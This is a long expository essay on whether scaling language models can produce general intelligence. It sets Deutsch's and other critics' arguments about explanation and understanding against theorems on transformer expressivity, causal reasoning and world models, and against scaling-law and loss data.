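The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees and points the same way all year, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half of the orbit and away from it for the other half. Sunlight that arrives at a low angle spreads over more ground. In Athens, at 38 degrees north, the midday Sun stands at 90 − 38 + 23.4 = 75.4 degrees at midsummer and at 28.6 degrees at midwinter. The sunlight on a patch of level ground is proportional to the sine of this angle, which is 0.97 at midsummer and 0.48 at midwinter, so the ground gets about twice as much midday sunlight at midsummer. The same geometry implies that Australia has opposite seasons,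 that there is a midnight Sun above about 66.6 degrees north, and that Jupiter, whose axis tilts by only 3 degrees, has hardly any seasons. If Australia had its winter in December, no small change to the theory could make it fit.

Chomsky, together with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, made a related distinction in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an essay in the New York Times. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, because of gravity, and that the apple would not have fallen without it. They held that programs like ChatGPT only describe and predict. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given a mathematical form to the gap between observing and explaining.)

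Their essay makes two complaints. One is that a language model is a bad theory of human language, because it could just as well learn languages that no human could. This may be true, but a model can use language without being a theory of it, just as a bird can fly without being a theory of flight. The other complaint is that the model has no explanations of its own. This would matter a great deal for scaling, but the essay offers less evidence for it. Chomsky and his co-authors suggested that such programs might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Current models read the sentence correctly, though they may lack an explanation of its grammar, as most English speakers do.

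In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagined an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but gives no reasons. Engineers who showed it the design of a spaceship might learn that the ship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and come up with a better design. This is an objection to the idea that ideal prediction, combined with planning, amounts to general intelligence.

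A defender of scaling could have a computer submit a billion designs to the oracle and keep one that the oracle predicts will fly. This works only if good designs are common enough. If a ship involves 200 yes-or-no choices, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10⁶⁰, and a billion attempts cover almost none of them. Engineers who know that the ship explodes because a fuel line runs too close to the engine can rule out a vast number of designs at once. So explanations look indispensable in practice, even if unlimited search could replace them in principle. But this also helps the case for scaling, because if developers reward a system for finding good designs in few attempts, training will favour anything that narrows the search as an explanation would.

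### Can training do the guessing?

Velthoven and Marcus follow Popper in making the unusually strong claim that seeing another white swan doesn't even make it more probable that all swans are white. They cite an argument by the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "all non-white things are non-swans". If a white swan supports the claim, then so does a red pen, which seems absurd.

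Statisticians who use probabilities to represent beliefs usually accept the pen as evidence that all swans are white, but point out that it is very weak evidence. For example, a world might contain 100 swans and a million non-white objects that aren't swans, and the rival theory might be that 99 of the swans are white and one is black. Picking a swan at random and finding it white has a probability of 1 if all swans are white and 0.99 on the rival theory, so it raises the odds of "all white" by about 1 percent. Picking a non-white object at random and finding that it isn't a swan raises them by about 0.0001 percent. The pen is therefore about 10,000 times weaker as evidence than a white swan, which mostly removes the absurdity.

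The claim that training only extracts regularities is also open to doubt. Training starts from random weights, which don't come from the data. Any setting of the weights is in effect a guess about what text is like, and training changes the guess when new text exposes its errors. Solomonoff's ideal predictor resembles Popper's picture more closely, since it begins with every possible program and discards those that the data contradict, although it also assigns probabilities to the remaining programs, which Popper would have rejected. The predictor favors short programs, which have few parts that could be different, so it has something like Deutsch's preference for explanations that are hard to vary.

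Deutsch can accept much of this, because he thinks biological evolution also creates knowledge by variation and selection. In his view, the knowledge in genes is useful but explains nothing. He told Sana that early humans must have had explanatory knowledge, because their technology had too many interdependent parts to have come from genes alone. On this account, training is a kind of evolution that gives networks instincts, as biological evolution does for most animals. The only criticism of a network's guesses during training is also a measurement of their errors, which doesn't show whether a guess is arbitrary or raises a new problem.

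The trouble for this answer is that evolution also produced people, without any theory of creativity. Velthoven and Marcus quote Deutsch, who compares building an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. An Effective Altruism Forum post by a follower of Deutsch, *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, compares belief in scaling to the old theory of spontaneous generation, in which maggots came from meat. But skyscrapers are not trained to fly, and natural selection did eventually turn simple organisms into people who can do physics. The better question is whether training a network is enough like natural selection to produce a similar result.

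Deutsch's own theory of how human creativity evolved is surprisingly favourable to language models. He thinks it evolved to help people acquire culture from each other. An ape can copy a simple movement, but copying a complex, purposeful activity requires guessing what the other person is trying to do. Our ancestors used this ability almost entirely to imitate each other, and only rarely to invent something new. If he is right, the pressure to imitate complicated human behaviour produced general creativity, and pretraining applies the same pressure. However, a child has only a few examples, so guessing the purpose helps immediately, whereas a network trained on trillions of tokens can get much further on surface patterns. Deutsch would presumably add that the human ability took an enormous amount of evolution to appear, and that nothing guarantees it will appear again.

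Other fields offer counterexamples to the claim that nobody can build what nobody understands. Engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics existed. Nobody could write down how people recognise a face or judge a position in Go, yet neural networks learned to do both. Researchers could train networks on these two tasks without a theory because they could measure success. Outside a few fields such as mathematics, nobody has a way to measure how good an explanation is. The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may still describe the present difficulty fairly well.

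### What understanding requires

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to assemble answers from symbols he doesn't understand. The answers are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their form, and that this is not enough to produce thoughts about things, which minds have. He concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

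Critics usually reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Those who think the system understands respond that the man would then be running a second mind he can't access.

People's intuition that nothing in the room understands is weak evidence, because they have no experience of anything like it. A network with 200 billion weights needs roughly 400 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A man doing one a second without sleep would take over 12,000 years to produce that token, and most Chinese answers run to many tokens. But the reply doesn't show that the system does understand.

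Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, but never sees the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate by them. They conclude that the octopus cannot learn meaning because it receives only the words.

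In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help against a bear, and it answered with nonsense. Models now give sensible advice, but text about bears and weapons is common, so this proves little either way. Current models also resemble the octopus less than the models of 2020 did. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn some meaning if its training data connected words to something else. Many models now train on images as well as text, and they run programs and receive the results.

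Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, do not think these additions help. They argue that images reach the model as ready-made numerical codes, and that search tools make it "more convincing rather than more knowing". They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, in which the model moves from one token to the next according to learned probabilities. Truth is not a goal of this process. A bigger model estimates the probabilities better, which in their view gives it more coverage but no access to the world.

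The description is correct but incomplete, since it would also fit a person typing one word after another. The important question is how the network produces the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no network can be looking up stored probabilities. It has to compute them, and that computation may or may not involve a model of the world. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say it doesn't, but this is an empirical claim about the inside of the network, and the graph doesn't show whether it is true.

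Researchers are divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-technology researchers, cited in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, 51 percent agreed that it could and 49 percent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, with different strengths.

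The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. On ability-based accounts, understanding the seasons consists only of being able to pass enough varied tests, such as answering new questions about them, spotting a bad answer and working out what would change if Earth's axis were not tilted. More demanding accounts also require something beyond these abilities. Searle requires a mind whose words are about something, and Bender and Koller require a link between words and what people mean by them.

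Philosophers also disagree about how explanation comes into it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, recalls a standard example. A child hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but can't say how wiring starts a fire, and so doesn't understand it. Earlier work in logic, which Wei builds on, puts the difference like this:

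knowing why P: the person knows that some t explains P

understanding why P: the person knows that some s explains why t explains P

For the seasons, P is that winter is cold and t is the tilt of the axis. The further explanation s is the geometry of slanting light, which explains why the tilt matters. Wei extends the scheme to levels of understanding, with a child's grasp of gravity near the bottom and a scientist's much higher. Other philosophers link understanding with compression, meaning a compact grasp of a subject from which a person can recover the details.

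If understanding comes in degrees, there may be no sharp yes-or-no answer to whether networks have it. A network could understand a little physics and more law, and scaling could improve its understanding. Deutsch, by contrast, holds that people are universal explainers, who can in principle create any explanation, and that a program either has this capacity or lacks it. On his view, progress in language models would not be a step towards AGI.

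Understanding matters for forecasting superintelligence only if it affects what a system can do. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and Searle assumes that his Chinese room answers perfectly. A system without the kind of understanding Searle had in mind would still be superintelligent by the usual definitions if it did better science than any human. If a lack of understanding does limit performance, there must be problems that the system fails to solve.

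Finding those problems can be hard, because a system can succeed at a test without having the ability being tested. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals. One warning is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reacting to small unconscious movements by his questioners. A psychologist exposed this by having people ask questions whose answers they didn't know.

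### What would change the critics' minds

Searle would not have accepted any performance as a refutation, since his argument assumes the machine performs perfectly. Test results can't refute Bender and Koller's argument from the definition of meaning either, but experiments can check their prediction that a system trained only on words would fail when it had to deal with something new. The charge that networks lack reasoning is the easiest to test, and Chollet has designed puzzles to do so, with rules that a solver can't have seen before.

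For a long time, Deutsch seemed to be one of those whom no performance could persuade that a machine had AGI. When Sana's interviewers asked him what would be a sign of AGI, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine. People could then use that explanation to write a program with general intelligence. He found language models useful as tools and thought they might have doubled his writing speed, but he called their direction almost the opposite of the one that leads to AGI.

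On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, put a different test to Deutsch in a public conversation. In Altman's scenario, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, a model called GPT-8 works out quantum gravity in a few years, giving physics the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model also "could tell you its story of how it did it", including the problems it had been thinking about and why it chose to work on this one. Altman asked whether that would be enough, even if it still looked like the output of a language model. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

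Deutsch conceded that people could recognise a GPT-8 built by scaling as a general intelligence, even though it would come without any theory of creativity. He didn't say he expected this to happen. His later comments, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, show that he cares about the story as much as the physics. He says that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", which is different from turning a prompt into an output. AI can already do much of the physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished physics problems that take leading researchers about a day each. GPT-6 Astra solved most of them, but physicists had chosen all of the problems.

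Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects. Deutsch can answer that a mind able to create one deep explanation could in principle create any other, since he believes in universal explainers. Patel challenged this belief on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asked whether quantum computing could be explained by the 21 to 24 percent of American adults who scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey and couldn't, for example, find the expiry date on a driver's licence. Deutsch replied that some people with brain damage would need better hardware as well as a new program. Anyone who finds this reply unconvincing has reason to test a GPT-8 on other subjects as well as physics.

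An early candidate is *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty spacetime. Chandrasekaran developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. One of its main results is that a region of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, from which he derives the known formula for black hole entropy.

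In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Oppenheim (2026) replied that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. He suggests that any candidate should derive the entropy of black holes by counting their microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity at large scales. In his view, Chandrasekaran doesn't count the states, assumes the symmetry as an axiom, and bases the large-scale limit on an operator he never constructs. Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory. By their count, the paper solves one, avoids seven, deals with six by assumption, and doesn't address the other seven. Oppenheim works on a competing theory, but he isn't the only critic.

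Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, found that two steps in the argument for finitely many states are not established. In the first, Chandrasekaran limits the size of a region by capping the reading of a kind of gravitational clock. Mogni shows that in a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible reading rises past any cap as the calculation includes finer detail, so no states are left. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory could avoid this problem. The second step joins regions together, and a key quantity in it is finite only if the number of states was already finite. Oppenheim independently raised a similar circularity objection.

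Even a correct paper of this kind would not have met Altman's conditions, because a human physicist chose the problem and worked on it with the model throughout. It is also hard to verify that a model has met the conditions. A language model can write a convincing account of how it made a discovery, just as the shoppers could explain their choice of stockings, so the evidence would have to be a record of the work itself. Physics also has no counterpart to Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof, so physicists might argue for years about whether GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity.

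## What mathematics proves about the limits of networks

The criticism that networks have only instinct is partly a claim about computation, and theorists have stated that part precisely. Each layer of a transformer does an enormous number of operations at once, but the fixed number of layers limits how many the network can do in sequence. Making the network wider doesn't raise that limit.

Theorists compare a transformer to a circuit of simple gates. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers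 without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with ideal weights. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs replace each layer with a small circuit and then join the circuits.

### Five shuffled objects

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging them. The first three are:

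1. Swap the first two, which gives BACDE.
2. Move the last one to the front, which gives EBACD.
3. Swap the second and fourth, which gives ECABD.

If the model writes down the order of the five objects after each instruction in a list of a thousand, every step is easy because it depends only on the latest order and the next instruction. Five objects have only 120 possible orders.

To answer in one pass, the network has to combine all thousand instructions within its fixed number of layers. It could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. That leaves 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list will need more layers than the network has.

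With only two objects, a network can take a shortcut by counting all the swaps at once, because the final order depends only on whether their number is odd or even. Shortcuts also exist for three and four objects. Nobody has found one for five, and David Barrington showed in the 1980s that such a shortcut would give a fixed-depth solution to every problem in the class NC¹. That would be surprising, because theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

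Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on tasks of this kind in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Without written steps, the models got the shuffling task right about 20 percent of the time, no better than chance. With written steps, even networks with few layers learned it. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder is a task with a parallel shortcut, and one layer was enough for its simplest version.

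The limit depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n. Trusted beliefs of this sort sometimes turn out to be false. Since 1999 theorists had derived many results from the exponential time hypothesis, which says that every method for solving a certain logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the proof. A month later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about computing with addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*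 (2026) that this proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, so it doesn't settle the shuffling question either.

Even if the limit holds, it matters less at practical lengths than it may seem. A million instructions need only 20 rounds of merging, so a network with 80 layers could handle them if each round took four layers. The theorem rules out a single network that works for every length, but it allows a series of deeper networks for longer lists, and developers do keep building bigger ones. An earlier post on Computational Complexity (2025) similarly describes trained networks as circuits that change when developers retrain them at a larger size. Adding depth helps less with problems that have no known parallel method, such as working out the output of a long circuit in which each gate depends on earlier ones.

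### How much written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it may generate before answering. The last row of the table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer with suitable weights can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
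| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the shuffles |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer program can compute |

The positive results rely on idealised networks. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network spreads attention equally over some tokens and ignores the rest, and they slightly change how it rescales its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of the result in the last row for the smoother kind of attention that real models use.

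A network can do only a limited amount of sequential computation in a single pass, and the results give "instinct" that exact meaning. Critics are right that a larger network of the same depth just has better instincts when it answers in a single pass. The limit goes away once a model writes intermediate steps, so the argument can't show that language models in general are unable to reason.

The table gives defenders of scaling only limited support. Polynomial time can still be far too long. If a problem takes n³ steps and the input has 10,000 tokens, the model would have to write a trillion tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubt that such lengths are practical. More importantly, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, given enough memory and time, but nobody would call it a superintelligence, because people had to write the programs. David Deutsch never disputed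 that machines can execute the steps of a theory once somebody has it.

### Learning causes from observations

Judea Pearl's criticism is about data. He divides questions about causes into three levels, which he calls a ladder:

- Seeing: how often do people who drink coffee in the evening sleep badly?
- Doing: how often would they sleep badly if somebody made them drink it?
- Imagining: if a person drank coffee last night and slept badly, would they have slept well without it?

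Pearl has said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting", which would leave it on the first level. Bishop (2021) quotes the remark in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* but goes further than Pearl. He thinks no computation understands anything, even if it reasons about causes. This is close to Searle's argument, and no theorem about data could settle it, whereas Pearl's criticism is easier to make precise.

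Suppose a woman drinks coffee on half of all evenings and sleeps badly on half of all nights. She sleeps badly after 80 percent of the evenings with coffee and 20 percent of those without. Two stories fit:

- Coffee harms her sleep. It raises the chance of a bad night from 20 to 80 percent.
- Stress causes both. She drinks coffee only on stressful evenings, and stress raises the chance of a bad night from 20 to 80 percent. Coffee does nothing.

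No number of ordinary nights could tell these stories apart, because they predict exactly the same records. They disagree about what happens if a friend hides the coffee every evening. In the first story she sleeps badly on 20 percent of nights. In the second she still sleeps badly on 50 percent, because half of her evenings are stressful. In Pearl's notation, the difference is between

P(bad sleep | no coffee) and P(bad sleep | do(no coffee))

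where "do" means that somebody sets the value from outside. The first quantity is 20 percent in both stories, but the second is 20 percent in one and 50 in the other.

Experiments don't settle questions at the third level either. Suppose a trial confirms the first story, and she sleeps badly on 80 percent of nights with coffee and 20 percent without. Coffee might cause bad sleep on 60 percent of nights, while on another 20 percent she would sleep badly, and on the last 20 percent sleep well, whether or not she drank it. Or coffee might cause bad sleep on 80 percent of nights and prevent it on the other 20 percent. Both possibilities fit the trial's results. After a bad night with coffee, the chance that she would have slept well without it is 75 percent (60/80) in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

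Elias Bareinboim and colleagues generalised this in the causal hierarchy theorem, published in 2022. For almost every system of causes, in a precise mathematical sense, even complete data from one level leaves some questions on the next level open. Neither more data of the same kind nor a bigger network can answer them.

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and people get round it by doing experiments or making assumptions, for instance that no hidden factor such as stress is involved. It doesn't confine language models to the first level, because their training text is full of reports about the other two. A medical journal's report of a randomised trial records what happened when somebody intervened, as does a programmer's note that deleting a line fixed the crash. A model that learns to predict such reports can pick up what interventions do from text alone. Models that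 act can also run experiments, for example by changing a program and running it again. Pearl's criticism still applies where existing reports don't answer the question, because a model then needs evidence from interventions or justified assumptions.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, proves that an agent that performs well when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. It also proves that the model becomes more accurate as the agent's decisions get closer to the best possible.

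The coffee example shows roughly why. An experimenter tells the agent that a friend has hidden the coffee, then offers it a choice between a sure payment and a ticket that pays $1 if the woman sleeps badly. A good agent takes the ticket when the payment is below the ticket's true value. If it switches to the payment at 20 cents, it is acting on the first story, and if it switches at 50 cents, on the second. The experimenter can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices alone by repeating this with many changes and prizes. The proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its choice doesn't affect the events it bets on.

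Richens and colleagues dropped the second assumption in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which deals with agents that act over many steps. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70 percent of pushes, and it can aim either for the door to open at most k times in its next ten pushes or for it to open more than k times. A competent robot prefers "more than k" for values of k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, so an observer can infer from its choices that the door opens about 70 percent of the time. Longer series of pushes give a more accurate estimate. The theorem covers any agent whose success rate stays close enough to the best possible across a sufficiently varied set of such goals. Agents that optimise only for the next moment need no such model.

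These theorems imply that a system that pursues all sorts of long-term goals nearly as well as possible must have some knowledge of how its world works. A critic can't grant that a system is this competent and still insist that it has only a bag of tricks. Pinker's "contraption of gadgets" would have to contain that knowledge somewhere. But the theorems assume an agent that is already competent, so they give no reason to expect that scaling will produce one. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, as a chess program can but a language model advising a company plainly can't.

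Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept of a world model loosely defined and notes that it covers everything from simple predictors to learned simulators. In the 2025 theorem, it means a set of probabilities for what follows each action in each situation. The robot's choices reveal the 70 percent probability, but not that the door sticks because the wood is damp. Deutsch's oracle, which predicts every experiment and explains none, would fully meet this definition. The causal model in the 2024 theorem comes closer to an explanation, since it also covers what would happen if parts of the environment changed.

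### Is learning to think like a person intractable?

The most sweeping negative claim comes from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people respond to different situations. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, whose responses are appropriate noticeably more often than random guesses would be. This is a very low bar for human-like behaviour, but they prove that no efficient method can always find such a program, even when one exists.

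The proof starts from a problem that theorists already knew to be hard. Either a short program predicts a given set of data perfectly, or no short program predicts it better than chance, and the task is to tell which. An engineer with an efficient learning method could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A score above chance would show that a short program predicts the data perfectly, so she would have solved the hard problem. The argument assumes that no efficient method, even a randomized one, can solve every problem in a large class called NP. This assumption is widely accepted and weaker than the hypothesis that was disproved in October 2026.

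Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The learning problem in the proof is hard because the data can follow any pattern, including ones built to defeat a learner. Human behaviour follows one particular pattern, which may be much easier to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a set of towns is hard in general but trivial if all the towns lie along one road. Guerzhoy also objected that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which fit some patterns far more readily than others.

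The reply seems to refute the proof as it stands. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about people, so similar reasoning would show that nobody can train a network to read handwritten digits, which students do as an exercise. Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that some parts of human thought are too hard to learn from examples, but to prove it they would have to show that those parts are among the hard cases.

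Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, goes further and concludes that neural networks can't reach AGI at any scale. Bui bases this on conceptual arguments, including Searle's Chinese room, and not on a theorem. Bui does fairly criticize the universal approximation theorem, which optimists often cite. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist for a network with enough neurons to match any continuous function as closely as anyone wants, within a limited range of inputs.

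### What a network can represent and what training finds

Most of the positive results above, including the table of written steps, describe what a network could do with the best possible weights, but training may not find those weights. François Chollet, in a passage that Bishop quotes, warns that even where a network of practical size could solve a task, "it may not be learnable". Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting the theorems with the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

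Training can fail to find a rule even when a small network can represent it. In one puzzle, some of 100 switches belong to a secret group, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of switches in that group are up. A network with a few hundred neurons can represent this rule exactly. But training works by small improvements, and here there are none to find, because a guess that is wrong about one switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, just like a guess that is wrong about fifty. There are about 10³⁰ possible groups, too many to try them all. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved in 2017 that the slopes that guide training carry almost no information about which group is right.

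Yet the puzzle is easy to solve with some algebra. Each example gives one equation about which switches belong to the group, and a little over 100 examples are usually enough to identify the whole group. A computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second. A network trained directly on the examples would almost certainly fail, but a language model that recognises the puzzle can write and run a short program to solve the equations, so its weights don't have to learn the secret group.

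## How ability has grown with scale, and how much of the growth is scale

Theory can't predict how well a trained network will perform, so researchers have trained many networks and measured the results. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, text and computing power. It is much less clear how this fall in error relates to ability, or how much of the recent growth in ability comes from scale.

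### The scaling laws

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with anything from a few hundred to 1.5 billion weights. As long as neither the size of the network nor the supply of text held a model back, its loss followed the kind of power law that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak scaling hypothesis:

L = (C₀ / C)ᵏ, with k ≈ 0.05

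L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements, and k sets how fast the loss falls. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, a little over a million. (The values of k that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report are higher.)

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the network from the text:

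L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite text. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger network and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about the same computing power to train 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which also did better on most tests. The best balance was about 20 tokens per weight. Kaplan's team had recommended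 using most of any extra computing power to make networks bigger, so for two years the industry had been building networks too big for their training text.

The formula predicts that with ten times the computing power, split evenly between size and text, Chinchilla would have had a loss of 1.86. That is only 4 percent lower, but the part of the loss that training can remove would have shrunk by 29 percent. It is an open question which figure is the better guide to ability, because neither formula includes ability. Both formulas are also just curves fitted to measurements. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but cite cases where the simple versions fail.

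### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. In November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures for 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that training a better compressor is the main source of intelligence in modern AI, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss.

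The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss L into e⁻ᴸ, the probability the model typically gave the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
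| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

On this measure, the chatbot of 2022 and a model that proves new theorems are only ten percentage points apart. That fits Branwen's idea that a network gains most of its intelligence from the last small reductions in loss. But OpenAI matched abilities to loss levels after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful because it is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

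According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. So the loss seems to measure roughly the quality of a model's fast response, which critics call instinct, and the gains from written reasoning must show up in other measures.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

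Kaplan's exponent can roughly convert these slopes into computing power. Starting from a loss of about 0.9, a fall of 0.022 takes 1.6 times as much computing power, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 45 times as much. The exponent comes from web text and older models, so it may be quite wrong for this code. Still, if developers had kept the same recipe and increased computing power by a constant factor every year, the formula would predict a curve that slowly flattened. A sudden downward bend would require either a large jump in the size of the training runs or a much better recipe.

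gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, the company could apply all that research and use computing power it had already acquired. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat.

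Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, gives this explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

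### What one company's code can show

The models did not train on the held-out code, which rules out simple memorisation. Using the same code for all 13 models also makes the series more consistent than a succession of public tests, each of which becomes too easy after a year or two. The series is good evidence on whether OpenAI's base models have got better at predicting OpenAI's code.

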